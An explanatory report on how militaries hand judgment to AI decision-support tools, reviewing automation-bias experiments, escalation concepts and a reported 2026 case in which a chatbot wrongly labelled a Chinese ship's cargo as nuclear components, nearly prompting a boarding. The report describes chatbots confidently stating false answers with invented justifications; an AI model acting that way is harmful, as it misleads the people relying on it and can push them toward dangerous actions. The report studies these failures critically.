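# AI-enabled cognitive offloading in military decisions, and its effect on escalation and attribution

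## What do militaries hand over to AI when they use it to decide?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft assessments that staff officers once wrote. Most of these tools are decision-support systems, which analyse information and make recommendations while a person formally decides. An essay on AI and command practice from E-International Relations (2022) traces the Pentagon's interest in such tools back to at least the 1960s, and in the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA spent a decade trying to build battle-management software to help commanders make sense of combat data. Militaries now use such tools more widely. *Beyond Targeting*, a study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender and Chinese experiments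 alongside the American Maven Smart System, for which every US combatant command held licences by early 2026.

AI tools take over mental work in military decisions, which may make conflict easier to start, harder to stop, or harder to trace to who acted and what they intended. Whether it does depends first on what work people hand over.

### Offloading, automation bias and delegation

*Cognitive Offloading*, a review by Risko and Gilbert (2016), defines cognitive offloading as using physical action to change the information-processing demands of a task so that it takes less mental effort. Its examples include tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone.

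Writers on military AI stretch this definition to mean handing part of a mental task, such as remembering, searching or judging, to a tool in order to reduce one's own effort. That wider sense is the useful one here, but much of the psychology concerns shopping lists, reminders and counting on fingers, and its results may not hold for judging whether a column of trucks is preparing an attack. Two findings still look relevant. In their highlights, reprinted by Neuroscience News in *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, Risko and Gilbert note that people offload partly according to how good they think they are at the task, and that they can be wrong about this. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, a review from Stony Brook University, reports that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory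 all along. A headquarters that plans with software and then loses its network to jamming might be in the same position.

None of this makes offloading bad. People also offload thinking onto each other (Armitage and Redshaw, 2024, *Can you help me?*), and generals have always done so with their staffs.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of West Point cadets with the general public, describes it as offloading in which people monitor the system and the task less than the technology's accuracy, or the importance of the task, would justify. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the resulting errors into omission and commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In 2016, for example, a Tesla driver watching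 a film died when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output. The British Post Office, for example, trusted a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, over substantial contrary evidence and wrongfully prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is the more reliable source.

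Applying any of these labels requires knowing how accurate the tool is. Quite possibly nobody knows this in a new war against an enemy who is trying to deceive the tool's sensors. Experiments can test how far trained users over-rely on such tools, but "too much" reliance has no clear meaning until someone has measured the tool's accuracy under the conditions of use.

Cognitive offloading is different from formal delegation of authority. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes automated self-defence, where a state in effect lets a machine initiate force in specific contexts, from decision support, where humans make the final decision. An institution delegates authority through orders and rules that others can read, whereas offloading happens in one person's head and may leave no record. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it has offloaded nearly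 all of the judgment, even though the officer still formally holds the authority to decide.

Whether a system supports human decisions or acts autonomously also affects which human weaknesses matter. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), people using decision support are still very open to framing effects (being swayed by how a choice is worded or laid out) and confirmation bias (favouring what fits their existing beliefs). These biases may have no effect once an autonomous system runs the whole defence against incoming missiles. Automation bias can still cause harm in that case, but earlier, when people judge how risky it is to hand the task over and what limits to set.

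### One decision, stage by stage

The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat decisions as a loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Because AI is much better at some parts of this work than at others, this section divides it into finer stages: collecting information, identifying what it shows, judging the other side's intent, generating options, choosing, acting and reviewing the result. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote after the US military had used such systems in Iran, describes a hypothetical strike that includes most of these stages.

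Militaries first hand over the collection of information. The system pulls together intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed troops moving. No human staff could read this much material at this speed, so offloading is easy to justify here. The weak point is the data. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that sensor placement and enemy deception can both skew it.

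To identify targets, the software combines these sources and gives analysts a ranked list. Each entry shows a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians and buildings.

The next step should be judging intent, meaning whether the vehicles are about to attack, settling in to defend, or sitting out as bait. In the hypothetical strike, the analyst skips this step and goes from the list straight to strike options. That is understandable in the middle of a war, when each side already assumes the other is hostile. Before a war, or at its edges, the decision depends mostly on intent, which is also what software is least equipped to judge. CSET separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which there are neither accurate models nor directly observed data. What the enemy will do stays uncertain however much information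 comes in, and data on combat is scarce anyway. A system can flag unusual behaviour by an adversary and attach a risk assessment, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list among the services such software could offer a senior commander. But a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can state a wrong answer confidently and make up a justification for it, so the fluency of an assessment of intent is very little evidence of its quality.

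Generating options suits software better. The analyst picks a target, and the system pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions in a way meant to spare civilians and friendly forces. Then new intelligence suggests that the target is preparing to move. The analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area, and the system returns a revised plan with a bigger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm.

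The targeting officer, the commander who authorises the strike and a military lawyer make the choice by weighing the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

After human approval, Maven can send target data and fire orders directly to artillery units. In air campaigns, US planners need 72 hours to get from a commander's guidance to aircraft taking off. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see high value in using AI in this process to manage target lists, allocate aircraft (much as parcel companies schedule deliveries) and draft the detailed orders. They are more cautious about using it to match weapons and aircraft to targets, where they say software can assemble the facts but cannot replace the planners' judgment.

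The last step is review, in which analysts compare imagery and reports to work out what the strike did. Tools like Maven already help with this. Mission reports then feed the next round of targeting. If the same system nominated the target and helped assess the damage, and misidentified the building in the same way both times, those reports can carry the error into later targeting decisions.

### What a person's approval controls

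A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before it happens. The hypothetical strike has several. Suppose the system had found 300 candidate sites and listed 20 of them. The commander can remove any of the 20, but nobody can restore the other 280 without knowing that they exist. If one of those was the real threat, the approval step gives no protection against that omission. This is the mechanism behind Rosen and Anderson-Samways' claim that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

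The essay in E-International Relations reaches a similar conclusion from military doctrine. It treats a decision as the output of a process, which it compares to a recipe in which replacing nutmeg with chilli powder changes the dish. US Army planners, for example, mark out "decision points" in advance, when they expect the commander to make a key choice, and usually list the courses of action for each. Following a battle closely enough to recognise a decision point is hard, which makes it an obvious job for AI. The commander would still choose, but software would have heavily influenced the timing of the choice, and the plan would have heavily influenced the options.

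Human staffs also filter information, and not always well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe target lists spread over spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggle to keep consistent, with mismatches that risk civilian deaths or fire on friendly troops. AI should be compared with that process rather than with an ideal commander who has read everything. The software's ability to fold many analytical steps into one recommendation, at a pace that leaves people little chance to check it independently, does seem new. A commander can ask a staff officer why a site dropped off the list, but whether anyone can get a faithful answer from the software depends on the system. For this reason, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require readable records of the software's reasoning. They also point to a gap in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy,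 which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), CSET analyst Lauren Kahn argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates "a false sense of security". She says that having a person approve a machine's output does not remove that person's automation bias, and can make things worse by adding to the load on someone already under stress. She also says that militaries and companies have never made human control a standard requirement when they hand work to tools.

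Her best example comes from aircraft carriers. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick while the flight computer sets the angle that will get the aircraft safely off the deck. A pilot who tries to correct the angle makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's flight manual, pilots should "attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching the launch closely. The pilot remains responsible while the computer steers.

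The catapult example refutes the idea that more human control always means more safety, but it is less useful for the cases that matter most for escalation. A catapult launch is a physics problem that the Navy can test repeatedly, and anyone on deck can see the result within seconds. Judging whether a rival's fleet is exercising or preparing to attack has none of those features, and CSET's distinction between physical and human prediction separates the two cases. Kahn does not claim otherwise. She lists accidents, misjudgments and inadvertent escalation among the dangers of over-reliance, and she recommends testing, training and doctrine that fit how people actually behave with machines.

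### From a misjudgment to a crisis

Striking the wrong target can widen a war, or start one, only if the other side reacts. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study of escalation for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. An escalation threshold is the point at which a state judges that an event calls for a more forceful response. A Taiwanese declaration of independence is a well-known threshold for Beijing. Thresholds exist in people's minds, so one side can cross the other's without realizing it, and RAND adds that leaders often do not know their own until something happens.

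Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the task. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles in the conflict as a major escalation. Accidental escalation happens when the act itself was not intended by the responsible leadership. Mistakes such as NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 can cause it.

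When nuclear weapons are involved, the concern is strategic stability, a condition in which no rival feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Two rivals who each trust that their missile submarines would survive an attack can wait to find out what a strange radar signal means, but if one of them loses that trust, it will start to see waiting as dangerous.

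Attribution of origin establishes who carried out an act, such as whose unmarked underwater drone damaged a pipeline. Attribution of intent, which is easily confused with it, establishes whether the act was ordered, mistaken or a malfunction. NATO was clearly responsible for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but China had to decide whether to believe that hitting it was an error.

Together, these pieces form a causal chain. When people offload judgment to a system, they have less time to question its output and can see less of how the system produced it. They then misjudge a threat, or something happens that no leader ordered. The other side misreads the act as deliberate, or as more hostile than it was, and responds with more force.

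The chain from offloading to war can break at any step. The offloading may be warranted, as on the catapult. Officers may use the time that software saves them to check its work. A duty officer may catch the error, and the other side may wait, telephone, or decide that the incident is not worth a war. As an illustration, if each of the three steps after offloading had a 50% chance of happening, one case in eight would run to the end. The true odds for a single decision must be far lower, though militaries make a great many decisions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes in a commentary (CNAS (2024)) that few wars have been truly inadvertent, breaking out without policymakers' authorisation. If that pattern holds, an AI-assisted war is more likely to start because a leader decides to fight based on a wrong picture of the situation.

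## Do military users rely on AI too much?

A wrong picture of the situation leads to a bad decision only if somebody believes it. In experiments so far, cadets and soldiers have mostly been warier of AI than legal and ethical scholars often assume. The common assumption, as the law lecturer Yahli Shereshevsky observes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), is that officers will believe their software so readily that human approval becomes a formality. However, the experiments were short exercises at a screen, and civilians who consulted a chatbot while solving puzzles accepted most of its wrong answers.

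### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final article published in 2024). Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They first completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

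In eight of the nine conditions, a "team member" offered an identification after each answer, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

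Horowitz and Kahn's main measure is the switching rate, or how often people changed their answer after hearing advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI (a mix of knowledge, familiarity and experience) switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI over-rely on it most because they overestimate how well they understand it, a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

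The curve shows who is easiest to sway. It is less clear whether those people rely on AI too much, because a changed answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would average 2.5, and someone who is nearly guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and reported the results in *What is Human in Judgment?* They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

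| | Cadets (2025) | Civilians (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice, overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier AI rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
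| Counted as rejecting right AI advice (same rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets switched a little over half as often as the civilians. They also gave nearly twice as much weight to an adviser described as well tested as to one described as still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between them. A military would want its officers to give tested software more weight, but the cadets were responding only to the description, since the researchers made both kinds of adviser right equally often. An exaggerated claim from a manufacturer might have had the same effect.

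The rates for following wrong advice look small partly because they are calculated across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to believe. The researchers conclude from them that both groups were far more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. But the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of the rounds. That makes about 519 rounds with advice, and the published percentages cover 516. If the count did exclude rounds in which the cadet was already right, cadets who got 77% of the practice rounds right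 would have turned down right advice almost nine times in ten. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer, so it is poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

The paper's descriptive tables give switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about double the rates in the main analysis, and the main text does not explain the difference. The descriptive tables leave out the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, but those were only about one round in nine. Including them would lower the cadets' rate to about 12%, still well above the 6.5% in the main analysis. In both sets of figures, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as civilians, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

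The bigger problem is that the two groups answered three years apart. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so most of the civilians had probably never used anything like it, whereas the cadets had had more than two years to get used to such tools. The researchers reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about technology, that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little, and that the important difference is the cadets' training. But the experiment measures how people react to an adviser described as an AI algorithm, and experience with chatbots could easily have changed that, even though the aircraft task is no harder or easier than it was.

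Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment found that background in AI affects switching. The cadets scored 0.41 on the index of AI background and the civilians scored 0.25, and the researchers concede that exposure since 2022 explains some of the difference. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after a statistical adjustment for AI background, practice scores, age and sex. But the adjustment models the effect of background as a straight line, whereas the earlier experiment found a curve. A civilian sample from 2025 would be a better test than any adjustment. The cadet experiment shows that West Point cadets in 2025 resisted bad advice better than young civilians in 2022, and training is one of several plausible reasons.

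### Strikes and shootings

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a task that is closer to approving an attack than sorting pictures of aircraft is. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system's interface and functions. The abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm.

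Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system. He found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

This is the best evidence against the assumption that military users rubber-stamp AI output, because the participants were military personnel and the system resembled one in actual use. However, it shows only that people deferred less to the software than to a human officer, not how much deference either deserved. If intelligence from the officers were more reliable, preferring it would be good judgment. A person could also approve nearly everything from both sources and still count as averse to algorithms by approving slightly less from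 the software.

Australian researchers found that simulated AI labels, whether right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on whether officer cadets correctly chose to shoot or hold fire. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 cadets in charge of a simulated remote gun in 2024. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger carrying either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone. Some clips carried labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

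Dobos and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether, and people tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

The cadets' independence from the software did not prevent serious errors. In one series of clips, they did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle. A standard reading of the published coefficients for the sharper footage suggests they chose correctly about 90% of the time with the rifle and 30% with the camera. If so, they shot most of the people holding cameras, and correct labels from the software did not measurably reduce these errors.

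### Explanations

One popular proposal is to make software show its reasons. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, as reprinted by Schneier, adding "explainable AI" features to the replica system reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations. Shereshevsky goes further, saying more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine sources.

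More trust in a recommendation is an improvement only if the recommendation is sound. In a targeting system, less aversion to AI recommendations means more approved strikes, and the system can give a detailed explanation for a wrong target as easily as for a right one. A useful test would measure whether explanations make people accept right recommendations more often and wrong ones less often.

In a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) reports that experienced professionals did better on cognitive tasks when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations, but that people who rated themselves as experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. People who did not consider themselves experts accepted more recommendations when the agent varied how it presented them from one to the next. This should worry designers, because changing the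 presentation adds no evidence that a recommendation is right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin draw a similar warning from earlier research in *What is Human in Judgment?* Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that push users to verify the output independently work better. For example, showing an analyst which satellite image to look at makes the output easier to check than a fluent paragraph about why a building is suspicious, which mostly encourages the analyst to agree.

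### Cognitive surrender

The strongest evidence of over-reliance comes from civilians. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 people, run at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and online. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and reserve "cognitive offloading" for deliberate delegation, such as using a calculator. Surrender is still an extreme case of offloading in the wider sense of the term.

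Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and, on others, confidently give the tempting wrong answer with a short justification.

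In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty. Those who consulted it accepted its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, but that figure exaggerates its influence because many people would have chosen the same wrong answers on their own. A fairer measure of the harm is the difference in accuracy between people without the chatbot and people with access to the faulty one, which was about 14 percentage points.

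Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by almost 12 points, although about half of its answers were wrong. The added confidence may matter to a military as much as the errors, because it gives an analyst less reason to express doubt or ask for another look.

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot, but it did not. In the second experiment, half the participants had 30 seconds per question. The deadline did create pressure, cutting accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But participants with the deadline consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for those with unlimited time, and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). When the chatbot was wrong, frequent users with the deadline got only 12.1% of questions right, but frequent users with unlimited time also did badly, at 20.4%.

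Rushing officers can still be harmful, because people did worse on the questions under time pressure, whether or not they relied on the chatbot more. Typing a question to the chatbot also used up some of the 30 seconds, which may have discouraged people from consulting it. Officers wouldn't need to spend that time typing if a targeting screen displayed its recommendation automatically.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but those who consulted the chatbot still accepted most of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave combined money and feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped. Soldiers have stronger reasons to be right, but they seldom get immediate feedback, and after a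 strike they may never learn whether the software identified the target correctly.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured reliance differently. Shaw and Nave's 79.8% covers only people who chose to ask the chatbot, while the West Point model's 8.3% covers cadets who received wrong advice whether they wanted it or not. Cadets also counted as following the advice only if they switched to it, so one who had already made the same mistake as the adviser did not count. Comparing the two numbers directly would make the difference between cadets and civilians look far bigger than it is.

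The order of events probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two sets of results. In the aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they heard any advice. In the Wharton experiments, which used trick questions, people could ask the chatbot before thinking about the question. Targeting software is closer to the Wharton experiments, since analysts usually start from a list that the system has already ranked. In this respect, the Wharton experiments may be a better guide to how people use AI in a headquarters, even though the aircraft task looks more military.

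How hard the advice is to check also matters. Comparing an aircraft's tail with a picture takes a glance, and the Australian cadets could look at the stranger's hands. Checking the chatbot's arithmetic takes effort, and most people who consulted it seem not to have done so. An officer who receives a judgment about a building hundreds of kilometres away may have no way to check it.

High stakes appear to make officers less willing to rely on AI, at least in the Israeli experiments, where aversion was strongest when many civilians might die. The team had wondered in advance whether officers would favour AI because it seemed objective or avoid it because of its limitations and gaps in accountability, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. But officers who refuse a strike in an experiment don't face the wartime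 risk that the target may later fire on their own side.

Distrust of AI does not always favour restraint. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Distrust prevents an attack when the software recommends one, but it can also cause users to attack against the software's advice. Military personnel who trust AI less than scholars feared are therefore not necessarily safer in a crisis.

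### What surveys leave out

The West Point survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes. A time limit of a few seconds per picture makes a task harder, but it does not reproduce the fourth night of a crisis, when an officer has slept badly and seen nothing but false alarms. We can't tell from these experiments whether tired people might rely on the software because thinking is hard or ignore it because they are sick of it.

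Surveys also don't show how people behave once they have come to trust a tool. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The advisers in the aircraft experiments were wrong about half the time, and so was the Wharton chatbot. Armed forces would be unlikely to field software that inaccurate. A good system might be right hundreds of times in a row, which would give its users good reason to stop checking it closely before it made a serious mistake. This seems the most important reason not to be reassured by the cadets' low error rates.

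The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission either. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so they had no chance to notice something the software had missed.

Participants in these experiments also decided alone, whereas an officer in a headquarters follows procedures approved by superiors and may have to justify overruling the system to a colonel. If those procedures tell people to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, they will make bad decisions even if they have no personal bias. In 2003, for instance, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because established practice favoured the automated settings, as Horowitz and Kahn recount.

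According to early reports, operators of Israel's Lavender system approved its targets within seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, commanders made the important decision about reliance before operators reviewed any targets, and testing operators for automation bias would have missed it. Kahn and her colleagues suggest studying this with experiments on whole teams.

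### Skill loss

A person can lose the ability to work without a tool even when they rely on it only as much as its reliability justifies. Losing a skill would be worse than losing access to stored notes, because reconnecting the network would not restore the skill, and an officer who can no longer interpret an intelligence picture unaided also cannot check the software's analysis.

Some direct evidence comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in which repeatedly deferring to AI recommendations during endoscopies appeared to make doctors perform worse without the software. Finding abnormal tissue on a screen is somewhat like finding vehicles in satellite images, but much less like judging what a rival government intends, which officers get few chances to practise with or without AI.

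For soldiers, the worry so far rests mostly on argument. Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for losing the capacity for ethical judgment through lack of practice. On this view, weighing whether to shoot is a skill, and soldiers who let software do it will be worse at it when the software fails or gives no guidance. Dobos and colleagues did not test this, and their cadets ignored the labels, so they would still have been practicing their own judgment.

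To measure skill loss, a military would have to test analysts before they got the software, let them use it for six months or a year, then test them again without it, alongside colleagues who had never had it. The West Point and Australian experiments did not do this, and the Israeli researchers do not report doing so. Some armed force may have run such a test without publishing the results.

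## How did a false AI-assisted report nearly lead US forces to board a Chinese ship?

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a chatbot's mistake apparently got past an analyst, into a formal intelligence report and on to the people preparing a military operation before anyone noticed it. CNN made the episode public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Experiments on reliance rarely test how a mistake spreads from person to person, because they usually study one person at one screen.

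### From the manifest to the boarding party

The analyst, who worked for US Special Operations Command, asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

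The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and called it off.

The analyst had offloaded both identifying the cargo and drafting the report to AI. Offloading the identification was the more obvious risk, but handing over the drafting also removed a chance to catch the mistake. An analyst who has to write down the basis for each claim may notice how little evidence supports it.

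People were involved at every stage. One person asked the question and sent out the report, and others prepared the operation and then stopped it. The Polish technology site Chip.pl, in *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), points out that the human safeguard therefore formally worked, but the error got too far for the earlier checks to be reassuring.

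### How good is the evidence?

CNN relied on unnamed sources, not all of whom support every detail. The table follows the breakdown in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. It adds one point from Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, which is that the ship's name and the exact date are not public.

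| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two unnamed sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two unnamed sources |
| The report was "entirely false" | One unnamed source |
| What the ship was carrying | Unknown |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government tool | Unknown |
| The ship's name and the exact date | Not public |

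"Nearly boarded" is a fair description if these sources are right, but the published accounts do not include enough detail to show how close US forces came. They leave out how far the boarding party was from the ship, whether a commander had given final approval and what the aircraft were doing. The aircraft might have been carrying the boarding party or just keeping watch.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is also a source's opinion. Perfil cautions that too little is public to tell whether the operation would have led to a clash. A similar dispute ended peacefully in 1993, after the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, which led to a bitter diplomatic quarrel. However, China had agreed to that inspection, and it would have been much more dangerous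 for armed Americans to board a Chinese ship without consent during a regional war.

Even the nature of the chatbot's error is unclear, because the real cargo is unknown. The chatbot might have made something up and presented it as fact, which is what much of the coverage means by calling the error a hallucination. It might instead have misread an ambiguous entry or drawn on intelligence that was already wrong. For example, vacuum pumps are used in ordinary industry as well as in enriching uranium, so a manifest that listed them could mislead a human analyst too.

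The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. It did not respond to CNN, but a Defense Department official later told the Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate this incident and an American strike in the Iranian city of Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* shows that their letter cites public reports and refers to a "potential" hallucination, so the letter is evidence that the senators took the story seriously but does not corroborate it. As of early October 2026, no inspector general appears to have announced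 an investigation.

Most other coverage retells CNN's article, so a dozen stories amount to roughly one piece of evidence. Some details changed in the retelling. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the boarding preparations to all four sources, while most accounts attribute them to two. Schuler quotes one source as saying that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the quotations to two different people. The Indian Express also credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the mistake, while other accounts mention only officials. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the error was discovered.

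Anyone can check these small discrepancies against the original article, but officers who receive an intelligence report may have no original to check it against.

### How sources drop out of sight

Intelligence is worth little without provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from and what people or software did to it afterwards. Without that record, readers cannot see how someone reached a conclusion. A photograph of a crate and a dockworker's guess about its contents might both be reported as "the ship is carrying centrifuge parts", but readers should not give them equal weight.

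News reports differ on how the chatbot in the ship case got its material. According to the Indian Express, the analyst gave it a mix of classified intercepts and public information. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes the chatbot itself combining public sources with secret intelligence in government holdings. An analyst who supplied the material could compare it with the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot found the material itself, the answer may have reached the analyst with no record of its sources, and the analyst may never have seen the intercepts behind it. An investigation should settle this early, because the first account calls for better checking by analysts and the second for software that shows what it retrieved.

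Summaries also lose uncertainty. Suppose that an intercept mentions "special equipment", an analyst writes that the equipment could be consistent with nuclear work, and a summary for busy commanders says that the ship is carrying nuclear equipment. Each version is shorter and clearer than the last, and only the final one is alarming enough to send aircraft. (This is an invented example, since the text of the real report is not public.)

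Expressing uncertainty as a single number can hide some of it. An opinion piece summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* recalls a 2011 meeting where President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. It describes a hypothetical AI system that merges their views into a probability of 63.7%, which would look precise but hide the disagreement and the assumptions behind it. For example, if five advisers gave estimates of 95%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 40%, the average would be 65%, the same as if all five had said 65%. A president should want to ask the first group why they differ.

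The same author worries that several agencies will use the same underlying models and data. Their assessments would then agree because they share a source, and a reader who didn't know this would mistake the agreement for confirmation. Readers can make the same mistake when many newspapers repeat one story, but they can usually see that the papers all cite the same source, such as CNN.

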